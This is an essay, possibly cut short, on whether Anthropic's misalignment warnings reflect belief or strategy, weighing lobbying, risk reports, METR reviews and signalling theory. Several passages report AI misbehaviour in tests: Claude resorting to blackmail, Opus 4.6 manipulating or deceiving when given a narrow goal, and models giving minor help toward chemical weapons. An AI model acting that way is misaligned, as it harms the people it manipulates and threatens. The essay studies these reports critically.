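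Safety advocates found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Transformer's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) lists the main objections. Auditors would certify themselves, so they could compete by offering the easiest audit. A court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but it wouldn't have to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

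An Anthropic spokesperson first defended the draft, saying that it represented the June framework and contained "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Days later Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, conceded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He said that the damage thresholds came from California law, that the power to halt a model needed safeguards against abuse, and that some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing a law that didn't constrain state or federal regulation.

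Cimino had compared the power to block a model to the emergency powers over unsafe workplaces and chemicals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterward. He thought Anthropic was putting its business interests ahead of safety.

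The draft is bad for Anthropic's reputation, but it doesn't fit Sacks's charge. Sacks accused the company of seeking heavy rules to burden others, but here it was privately asking for light rules that would mainly have protected developers like itself from the government. Anthropic had recently come to want such protection because the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk and the White House had shut down its models in June with no formal procedure for doing so. This is regulatory capture in the broad sense, since Anthropic was trying to shape a law in its own favor. But it has nothing to do with keeping out startups, and frightening the public about AI would be an unlikely way to get a weaker law.

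The draft also differed from Anthropic's public position. It would have let companies choose lenient auditors, which the June framework would have prevented. Someone who thinks the company's public warnings are for show can point to that difference. It could also be the usual gap between what a company wants and what its lobbyists think Congress will pass, although the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors evidently thought Congress might pass more. Parts of the draft did address misalignment seriously. Transformer says the draft's provisions on models that escape containment and on AI that automates AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

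### A speed limit for everyone

At the end of November 2026, Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside AI companies, pacing of frontier development, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models at an increasing pace. *Dario Amodei Tells Congress How to Regulate AI, Again* (Terry, 2026) notes that these rules would apply to all frontier AI companies. The speed limit targets misalignment more directly than most of Anthropic's earlier policies, because it responds to the fear that people could lose the ability to monitor and control the models.

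Anthropic also voluntarily adopted a short version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the law Amodei has in mind would require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

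Some of the people most worried about AI found this far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revisits his earlier comparison of the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei suggesting 50. Häggström thinks the driver should stop, and after reading the new essay he raised Amodei's suggested speed to 85.

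The suspicion of self-interest is different here because Anthropic is no longer the underdog, and a company in the lead benefits if every company has to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out after Amodei's first essay that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

Whether Anthropic would benefit depends on how the rule works. Suppose it is three months ahead of a rival. If both have to slow down equally, Anthropic keeps its lead. But if only a model that advances the frontier has to wait, Anthropic waits 60 to 90 days each time while the rival catches up with models that don't trigger the rule. Anthropic's voluntary wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a law with the same wording would put the company at a disadvantage while it leads.

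Nitzberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations* that Anthropic's shares rose on the day Amodei shared the essay. Parekh reported that they were up about 8% in early trading. Investors may have bought shares because they expected the rules to protect Anthropic from competition, or the price may have been recovering after falling below its offering level the week before. One morning's trading in a stock that had been public for 11 days is too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

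Amodei wants the United States to keep restricting exports to China, where several companies release open-weight models. Sacks didn't mention this policy in his post, but it is the one that would most plainly hurt Anthropic's competitors, including some of the cheapest. However, Amodei's stated reason is that authoritarian states mustn't build powerful AI first, and a company could make that argument without mentioning misalignment.

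### Why don't the biggest companies do the same?

The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in December 2024 that the technology industry doesn't behave as though fear of AI were good for business. Nine of the ten most valuable companies in the world were technology firms. If talk of extinction sold products or brought favorable laws, their leaders should have been talking about it too. Of the people then running those firms, only Musk had said outright that AI could end humanity. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI as capable as people. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that train AI, compared the technology to a microwave oven.

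Zuckerberg apparently expected such talk to frighten lawmakers into passing laws he would dislike. In Cade Metz's account of the dinner with Musk, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook were endangering the world.

Lovely was answering people who think the whole industry made up the risk of extinction. His argument is strong against them but much weaker against Sacks, who accused Anthropic alone. Microsoft sells office software and Amazon sells nearly everything, so a public panic about AI could cost them far more than it brought in. Anthropic sells little besides Claude, and in 2024 it was competing for attention with companies many times its size, so it could have benefited from warnings that were bad for Microsoft.

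Lovely also noticed that Altman and Amodei had both become more optimistic in public as their companies grew, and he suspected pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators. If warnings were profitable, we would expect both men to have kept making them. But Amodei became more alarmed again in 2026, when Anthropic was larger than ever and about to sell shares, so his tone hasn't simply followed the company's commercial interests.

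By then rivals were asking for rules as well. OpenAI's policy framework called for evaluations of severe risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most commentators immediately asked why OpenAI wrote the framework. Berkowitz reported that in September the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace, even if it meant less growth. Perhaps they all hope to keep newcomers out, but that motive would apply to OpenAI and Google as much as to Anthropic, so it couldn't explain why Anthropic emphasized misalignment before they did.

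When Anthropic began emphasizing misalignment, expensive rules would have threatened the company. Its annualized revenue was about $87 million in January 2024, and a $20 million audit bill would have taken almost a quarter of that. Google could easily have paid the same bill. The founders might have expected such rules to benefit Anthropic once it was rich enough, but the company would have had to survive them until then.

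## Do Anthropic's leaders believe what they say?

Anthropic's warnings can bring it recruits, customers and attention, and its leaders could want all of these and still believe the warnings. They could also hold that belief honestly because it suits them, a possibility often missed by people who ask only whether they are sincere or lying.

### Belief, convenience and pretense

Suppose testers find, the day before a release, that a new model sometimes deceives them. A chief executive who was only pretending to worry would release the model and have someone write a paragraph about safety, while one who acted on a belief in the danger would delay the release, even if this cost her company a lot of money.

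Another executive might think about it overnight and conclude that releasing the model is safer, because customers would otherwise use a rival's model that is probably worse. She means it, and she may be right. But if she would have found an argument for releasing it whatever the testers had told her, her belief has become a rationalization for what suits the business.

An executive could warn about misalignment because the evidence persuaded her, because the belief is convenient, or because she is pretending, and her speeches could sound the same in each case. If she were pretending, she would probably talk differently in private, so a leaked conversation could expose her. If she held the belief because it was convenient, she would sound equally worried everywhere, and only her decisions when safety and profit conflicted would reveal it. The alarm that Anthropic's staff expressed in their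 internal chat after Coxon resigned is therefore some evidence that people at the company aren't pretending, but it doesn't show whether they believe what they do because it's convenient.

How much danger the leaders claim to believe in also matters. Dario Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25% covered every kind of catastrophe, not just those caused by misalignment. In July 2025 he said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people would be unable to control the technology. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a critical forum post, quotes his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", in which he called "doomerism" a false and self-fulfilling belief.

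Amodei's stated view is that disaster is possible and that careful work can make it less likely. He has never claimed that disaster is almost certain, so the fact that he continues to build AI doesn't show that he is pretending. Critics who do think disaster is almost certain sometimes conclude that he can't be sincere, because in his place they would stop building AI at once.

### What the company has given up

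Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. *Core Views on AI Safety* says that the company wanted to be careful about demonstrating what frontier models could do, and that it began offering Claude once the public had access to models nearly as good. In the meantime, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which became far more popular with consumers than Claude has ever been.

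By waiting, Anthropic may have lost the chance to own the most famous product in the industry. But hardly anyone in the spring of 2022 expected a chatbot to become so popular, so Anthropic probably thought it was giving up much less, perhaps some early revenue and attention. It also had few staff and little computing power, which are ordinary reasons to wait. Still, the decision brought no publicity at the time, and it is more closely connected to misalignment than most others that people cite, because a faster race would leave less time to work on alignment.

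Anthropic has also published a lot that makes its own models look bad. In February 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had, in some tests, knowingly given small amounts of help to "chemical weapon development and other heinous crimes" (Axios, *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns*, 2026). Opus 4.6 also seemed more willing than earlier models, including other developers', to manipulate or deceive when told to pursue a narrow goal single-mindedly.

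The company's August 2026 risk report was more embarrassing because it included some of Anthropic's own failures. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog's summary, notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous material.

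Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several other admissions. Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behavior during a production run, and had let agents with access to sensitive resources run unmonitored. It had also exposed models' written reasoning to pressure from grading, a mistake much like the one Google later disclosed about Gemini 4 Argon.

METR reviewed the report's section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and made no redactions. They changed some wording after feedback from the company, but none of their conclusions.

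It is hard to say how much these admissions have harmed Anthropic. Critics and competitors can quote them, but Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly, and no customer is publicly known to have left because of them. They are still some evidence against the theory that the leaders are pretending, because a company that only wanted to look careful could have published research on hypothetical future models and said nothing about its own unmonitored agents.

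The seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Amodei owns about 2% of the company, worth around $30 billion at the public offering's valuation of $1.5 trillion, so he would give away about $24 billion and keep $6 billion. The founders can revoke their pledges, so they give up little until they donate the money, although breaking a pledge would be humiliating.

Even if every founder keeps the pledge, that would show generosity more than worry about misalignment, because the money could go to vaccines, which Amodei was considering donating to long before he wrote about AI. The pledge is evidence against the idea that the founders warn about AI to get rich. It is weaker evidence about whether they want power, since they can give away their ordinary shares and keep the special share that carries a majority of the general vote.

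A plan to give money away can also make commercial success feel like a duty. If Anthropic's value doubled, Amodei could give away $48 billion instead of $24 billion. Someone who expects that money to save lives has an unselfish reason to want the company to grow, and may find it harder to notice when growth and safety conflict.

#### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in 2026 was the most obviously expensive of these decisions. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump announced in February that the federal government would no longer use Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

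Anthropic sued, and in August a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment rights. In September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as Nolan reported in October. The company warned investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

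The quarrel also helped Anthropic compete for researchers. According to a summary by TBPN Digest (2026), Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, thought that most people in San Francisco's AI industry agreed with Anthropic about resisting broad government access. He expected OpenAI to face tension with its own researchers because it had accepted the Pentagon's business. But recruiting would be a strange reason to provoke a government that could bar Anthropic from federal work and frighten its other customers.

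The refusal therefore shows that Anthropic's leaders will accept serious consequences for a principle, but it is much weaker evidence that they believe misalignment is dangerous. A surveillance system that tracks the people the government wants tracked is doing what its makers and users intended. Autonomous weapons are more relevant to misalignment, because a misaligned model could do terrible harm if it controlled one, but the dispute was mainly about how people would choose to use Claude.

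### What critics hold against them

#### The loosened commitments

Anthropic promised in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if a model became too capable for the safeguards it had ready. In February 2026, in the policy's third version, it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally and replaced fixed levels of required safeguards with a duty to make a "strong argument" that the risks were under control. Anthropic usually judges for itself whether the argument is strong enough. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should have to do.

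Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, took the change as a sign that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. She had always thought the policy focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm chatbots do now.

Anthropic responds that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe if others carried on with weaker safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the new version, argued that it still served the main aims of the old one. Anthropic also promised risk reports every three to six months. Karnofsky thought the people writing them would find it easier to be honest because a bad result doesn't automatically block a release.

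That reply is reasonable, but Anthropic could have given the same reply in 2023, when it made the original promise, because other companies were already racing then. Keeping the promise later became more expensive. No model in 2023 was close to the limits that would have required a pause, but by 2026 a long pause could have cost Anthropic billions of dollars. The leaders had hoped their rivals would follow their example, and may have learned that they would not. They may also have found the argument more persuasive because it gave them a reason to avoid that cost.

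#### Building at full speed

Anthropic's critics also ask why people who fear AI are building it so quickly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Much of the increase probably came from AI doing AI research, the process Amodei says he wants to slow down.

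In September, an Anthropic spokesperson said the world would benefit if the industry adopted "a lawful, verifiable way" to pace the release of powerful models (City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). Anthropic has since delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for an industry agreement, so it is no longer quite accurate to say that the company is developing models at "full speed".

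Leaders can fear powerful AI and still race to build it. Suppose an executive thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company builds very powerful AI first and 15% if her own company does. If racing gives her company an even chance of being first, the average risk falls from 20% to 17.5%. By her own estimates, she should race as long as the added competition raises the risk by less than 2.5 percentage points.

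That calculation depends on her company being the safer one. If the figure is 20% whoever wins, racing can only do harm. Leaders have strong reasons to overrate the care their own company takes, and almost no way to check, because nobody has yet built AI powerful enough to test it. So racing is not good evidence that Amodei is pretending, but his decision to race may rest on a belief that is convenient for him, that Anthropic is safer than its competitors.

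#### METR's finding

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's own leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

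METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had earlier criticized the equivalent section of the February report, objecting that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it fully automated it.

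Both problems made the situation look calmer than it may have been, which suited a company about to sell shares. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is numerically trivial, but a reader who saw only "not yet" would have missed Anthropic's own doubt. The wording fits a convenient belief quite well, but it fits deliberate deception less well because Anthropic gave METR the private version, along with much other confidential data. Outsiders know about the difference only because of that access.

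Anthropic limited what METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That may explain the missing evidence, but it doesn't explain the firmer wording in August. On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

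#### The MisAnthropic Statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, whose 2023 statement on extinction Amodei had signed, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. They also accused it of using "safety branding" to attract investors and employees while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that served its own interests.

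*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed within a week. They included Nobel laureates and several well-known mathematicians, few of whom are likely to have inside knowledge of Anthropic. Some other signatories have a stake in the argument. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes the open-weight models that strict rules could limit.

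They also disagree about whether the danger is real. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Guillaume Verdon started a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Soares could sign because he thinks Anthropic does too little about misalignment, and Verdon because he thinks it talks about misalignment too much.

Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". He described something closer to a sincere but convenient belief than to the pretense that the phrase "safety branding" suggests.

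Anthropic's general defense appeared ten days later in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). A spokesperson said the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful company could also succeed commercially. On this view, the plan depends on money and safety branding, because other companies won't copy a careful competitor that fails. The defense would be stronger if it included a way to tell when the race was going in the wrong direction.

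Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. That judgment has little to do with whether its leaders are sincere. Someone might hold it simply because Anthropic is ahead, and a sincere company in the lead could be more dangerous than a cynical one far behind.

### Belief as a license

*Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) gives the most developed account of how Anthropic's leaders could be both sincere and self-interested. Thompson has some sympathy for the cynics who think the company frightens people for marketing, but he concludes that Anthropic's safety arguments work because, for the people making them, "they aren't justifications". In his view, they believe they alone take superintelligence seriously, and so feel able to do things that would otherwise look ruthless.

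His best example comes from the June 2026 release of the Fable model. Anthropic announced that when customers used Fable to develop frontier language models, it would make Fable less effective without telling them. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic said it didn't want to speed up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards, but the restriction would also have hampered its competitors. It soon ended the secrecy and instead began sending such requests to an older model and notifying the user.

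Thompson's first reaction, quoted in Reece (2026), was that a business analyst sees a hard-nosed decision to cut off competitors where Anthropic's employees see a regrettable but necessary safety decision. He doesn't think either side has to be wrong about the facts. He made a similar point about Anthropic's decision to keep Fable users' data for 30 days. The company said it needed the data to catch people trying to get around its safeguards, but he could imagine Anthropic later finding a safety reason to train on the data too.

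Such a pattern can appear without anyone lying. Suppose Anthropic's staff propose ten equally useful safety measures in a year, five that help the business and five that hurt it. If management adopts all five that help and only one that hurts, it can give an honest safety reason for each. An outsider would still see that it favored the measures that helped the business. The managers might not notice, because they would remember the reasons for the six measures they adopted better than the reasons for the four they didn't.

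Thompson compared Anthropic to Apple, which presents its self-serving decisions as good for users and is often right. He respects this approach because it is effective, and contrasts it with OpenAI, where he thinks researchers and the consumer business were in conflict for years. He also fears it, because people who are sure of their own good intentions can justify nearly anything, and Anthropic is building something much more powerful than a phone.

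Gruber (2026), who writes about Apple, went further and compared Anthropic to a religious organization. When Apple took its devotion to design too far, he wrote, the result was a $20,000 gold watch, which harmed nobody. He doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence, but concedes that nobody can be sure Anthropic's believers are wrong.

Thompson exaggerates when he writes that every policy change at Anthropic happens to be great for business. The Pentagon dispute was not, and delaying the next model probably wasn't either. Even keeping customers' data seems to have hurt the business, since Mowshowitz named it as one reason the company's growth slowed. Thompson also infers from the Fable restriction that Anthropic thinks nobody else should build frontier models. The company gave a narrower reason, which was that other developers might not have safeguards to match the risks.

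His account would explain why Anthropic's leaders keep talking about misalignment even when a statement hurts them. If the belief helps unite staff and justify the company's plans, dropping it would hurt Anthropic far more than occasional bad press. But he wrote mainly about control over AI, and misalignment is only one reason to want that control.

Anthropic found that Claude would sometimes resort to blackmail in a contrived test, and later said on X that this behavior originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* calls this explanation "all too convenient" for an AI company. The explanation can make people who write about the dangers of AI seem responsible for them, and it suggests that better training data might solve much of the problem.

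The critic also argued that Anthropic's research hadn't established the explanation. The researchers had reduced the blackmail by training Claude on examples of careful reasoning about ethical dilemmas. This method would probably have worked just as well if Claude had learned the behavior from stories about people blackmailing one another, or if its later training had given it a weak drive for power.

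Several commenters disagreed. One pointed out that training on positive stories about AI also improved the model's behavior and that the effect survived further training, which is some evidence that such text matters. Others thought the researchers mentioned the theory because they believed it. Both sides could be right, since a theory can be convenient, sincerely held and partly true. Anthropic also published the Hacker-Opus research, which was not convenient for the company. It would be more worrying if it published only convenient results.

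### Does belief explain the difference between companies?

If Amodei is entirely sincere, that would help explain why Anthropic talks about misalignment, but not why it does so more than other companies, unless their leaders are less worried or less free to act on their worry. Altman, Musk and Legg have all voiced similar fears. Google, Meta and OpenAI have also been willing to let outsiders look for the problem. In early 2026 they joined Anthropic in a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from the AI agents the companies use internally, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

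A more precise explanation is that the companies differ in how many senior people hold the belief and how much authority those people have. Two chief executives might both put the risk at 15%. At one company, 15 of the 20 most senior people might agree, including those who allocate computing power and approve releases. At the other, only three might agree, all of them in a safety department. A chief executive who lost interest in misalignment would face resistance at the first company and hardly any at the second.

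This fits Anthropic and OpenAI fairly well. Anthropic's founders run the company and control most of its votes. At OpenAI, Sutskever and Leike were at least as worried in 2023, but by Leike's account their Superalignment team struggled to get computing power. The people at OpenAI who believed most strongly in the risk couldn't decide how the company spent its resources.

Google DeepMind's leaders answer to a parent company with other priorities, and Zuckerberg controls Meta but doesn't share Amodei's fears about misalignment. xAI is harder to explain, because Musk controls it and has voiced the same fears as Amodei. Perhaps his concern isn't enough if few of his staff share it, or perhaps he doesn't act on it. Nobody outside xAI has good evidence about how its senior staff see the problem.

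Like the explanation based on the founders' research experience, this one is easy to fit to five companies after the fact, but it does make a prediction. Anthropic had grown to more than 5,000 employees by November 2026, and former employees told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. If the number of believers matters most, the company's emphasis on misalignment should weaken as people with other interests fill its senior jobs, but little should change until the founders leave if authority matters more.

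## What evidence could tell the explanations apart?

Outsiders can't check what Anthropic's leaders believe, but they can ask whether the company says and does things it would choose only if its leaders were worried about misalignment. Economists worked out much of the theory behind this test decades ago by studying situations in which one side knows something the other doesn't and has a reason to mislead.

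### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that doesn't itself leave the speaker worse off, so an insincere speaker can make it as easily as a sincere one. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from cheap talk in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982).

Their main example can easily be adapted to AI. Suppose the head of an AI company knows how dangerous AI is on a scale from 0 to 100, and a lawmaker knows only that every value is equally likely. The lawmaker wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants, but the company head wants them 5 points stricter, perhaps because strict rules would hurt his competitors.

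If the lawmaker believed his exact numbers, he would say 45 whenever the truth was 40. She knows this, so she can't rely on exact numbers, but she can still learn from vaguer statements. With a bias of 5 points, he can credibly tell her at most whether the danger is low (below about 13), medium (13 to 47) or high (above 47). He won't say "high" when the truth is 40, because she would then set the rules at about 73, and he wants only 45. If he wanted rules 25 or more points too strict, she could learn nothing from him.

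Cheap talk can therefore be informative when the speaker and listener want nearly the same thing. Someone who thinks Anthropic gains only a little from alarm can reasonably conclude from its warnings that the danger is serious, without trusting Dario Amodei's range of 10 to 25%, while someone who thinks it gains a lot should ignore both the warnings and the range. The same reasoning applies to Mark Zuckerberg's reassurances, except that his bias would be toward understating the danger.

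### Costly signals

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how an action can be more convincing than words. In his model, some workers produce twice as much as others, but employers can't tell which ones. Education teaches nothing useful, but the more productive workers find it easier.

Suppose a degree raises a worker's pay from 1 to 2, and getting it costs a productive worker 0.75 and an unproductive one 1.5. The productive worker gains 0.25 from the degree, while the unproductive one would lose 0.5. Only productive workers get degrees, so employers are right to pay more to workers who have them. If the degree cost everyone 0.75, everyone would get one and employers would learn nothing from it.

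So an expensive signal is evidence of sincerity only if it is worth sending for a sincere party and not for an insincere one. For example, if delaying a model costs $1 billion in sales, leaders who fear the model may think the delay is worth it. Leaders who are pretending to fear it would delay only if they expected to gain at least $1 billion from new recruits, contracts or goodwill.

Outsiders can't tell from a profitable safety measure whether a company cares about safety or only about money, though the measure is just as useful either way. If a safety test costs $10 million and brings in $30 million of extra business, both kinds of company will run it.

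Much of what Anthropic does may fit both sincere concern about safety and commercial interest. In a September draft of its prospectus, the company called building trustworthy AI "a collective responsibility" and said that "the market will reward it", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). If the market does reward it, rivals have a reason to copy Anthropic, which is what the company says it wants. But the more the market rewards safety work, the less anyone can learn about Anthropic's motives from the safety work it does.

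Outsiders also tend to see how an action hurts a company more clearly than how it helps. The Pentagon dispute threatened Anthropic's sales but also helped the company compete for researchers, and nobody has published an estimate of what that advantage was worth.

### Where the explanations disagree

The table shows what to expect in four situations if each explanation were the only cause of Anthropic's emphasis on misalignment.

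| Explanation | The message starts to cost sales | The audience changes | The founders leave | Rivals adopt the same message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' research history | Continues | Same danger, less technical detail | Fades, unless the researchers they hired take over | Continues |
| Effective altruism | Continues | Same danger, without the movement's vocabulary | Fades, unless successors share its ideas | Continues |
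| Recruiting | Continues while the recruits are worth more than the lost sales | Strongest where applicants can hear it | Continues | Becomes more extreme or gives way to another pitch |
| Business customers | Stops | Strongest with buyers, and mostly about reliability | Continues | Gives way to another selling point |
| Public-benefit structure | Continues | Strongest in formal reports | Continues if the trustees insist | Continues |
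| Publicity | Stops | Strongest with the press, weakest with investors | Continues | Becomes more extreme or stops |
| Favorable regulation | Continues while the hoped-for law is worth more than the lost sales | Strongest with lawmakers | Continues | Continues, since allies help pass laws |
| Sincere belief | Continues | Same danger, different words | Depends on what successors believe | Continues |
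| Convenient belief | Leaders find good reasons to say less | Same danger, different words | Depends on what suits successors | Continues, with reasons why Anthropic is still safer |

In the table, research history and effective altruism look almost the same as sincere belief because they explain where the belief came from, so evidence for either usually supports sincere belief too. No single situation separates all nine explanations. For instance, lost sales would be strong evidence against the customer and publicity explanations but little evidence for or against the recruiting explanation.

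Rivals have started to emphasize misalignment too. OpenAI gave it much more attention in 2026, but Anthropic's leaders didn't drop the subject that autumn. This is slight evidence that publicity isn't the only motive, though a few months is a short time to change a company's whole image. It is too early to tell whether the emphasis will last after Anthropic's founders leave.

### A calculation with invented numbers

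Evidence favors one explanation over another to the extent that it is more probable under the first. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable it is. Multiplying the starting odds between the two explanations by the ratio for each piece of evidence in turn gives the odds after all the evidence.

Every number in the next table is invented. "Belief" means Anthropic's leaders talk about misalignment because they fear it, and "strategy" means they do so because it benefits the company. The odds between the two start at 1 to 1.

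| Evidence | Probability if belief | Probability if strategy | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company publishes embarrassing findings about its own models | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 1.6 to 1 |
| Its leaders worried about AI before they had a company | 50% | 10% | 5 | 8 to 1 |
| It plays the danger down for investors | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 4 to 1 |

Odds of 4 to 1 mean a probability of 80% that belief is the right explanation.

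Most of that confidence comes from the 5, so it matters whether a figure that high is reasonable. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) makes the case for it by citing a 62-page record of a debate on October 27, 2013, in which Amodei discussed strategy for dealing with superintelligence with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Amodei didn't work in technology at the time, so he had no AI company to promote. In a 2017 podcast, he said he mainly worked on safety and worried about an arms race between AI developers.

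But many people who worried early, including Altman and Musk, went on to run companies that now talk less about misalignment. Early worry also doesn't explain why a company still talks about the subject more than a decade later. A reader persuaded by this might raise their estimate of the share of strategic companies whose leaders worried early from 10% to 25%. That lowers the ratio from 5 to 2, the final odds to 1.6 to 1, and the probability of belief from 80% to about 62%.

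Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. This is good evidence against the idea that companies made the danger up. But it should barely change the odds between explanations for why Anthropic emphasizes the danger, because a company looking for publicity would also be happy to repeat a warning that independent experts give.

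#### More than one motive

Anthropic's leaders could easily be motivated by both belief and strategy, but the calculation treats the two as alternatives. A revised calculation could include three possibilities that start out equally likely: belief alone, strategy alone, and both together. It would use the invented probabilities from the table, plus three more for a company with both motives: a 70% chance of publishing embarrassing findings, a 50% chance of having leaders who worried early, and a 60% chance of playing the danger down for investors.

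Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.12 for belief alone (about 33% of the total), 0.03 for strategy alone (8%) and 0.21 for both (58%). The explanations that include belief make up 92% of the total, and those that include strategy make up 67%. The evidence that seemed to favor belief over strategy now mostly favors a mixture, which people may overlook when they argue about whether Anthropic is sincere or strategic.

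#### Evidence that overlaps

Multiplying ratios is also valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent once an explanation is assumed. Amodei's 2013 debate, his 2016 paper on accidents and his 2017 podcast all show early concern. If each had a ratio of 5, the combined ratio would be 125. But someone who debated superintelligence in 2013 was likely to write and talk about AI safety later, whatever his company's motives turned out to be. If the debate keeps its ratio of 5 but the paper and podcast get only 1.2 each, the combined ratio is about 7.

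Critics can make the same mistake and exaggerate the case against Anthropic by counting its loosened safety commitments, leaked draft bill and careful prospectus as three separate signs of insincerity. All three might have resulted from the pressure on a company about to sell shares.

### What Anthropic told investors

For years Anthropic warned about AI mainly in essays, interviews and research, where exaggeration carried little legal risk. In October 2026 it filed an S-1, a registration statement for investors. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company, its directors and its underwriters if this statement misleads them about something important or leaves it out.

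State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) described the company's dilemma on September 9, before the filing was public. If Anthropic stated the danger as bluntly as its own staff did, any future opponent in court could use the filing as an admission. If it said less, it would contradict what Evan Hubinger, its head of alignment science, had just said in public. The article predicted that Anthropic would present the danger as a risk of regulation, reputational damage and legal liability.

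#### The risk section

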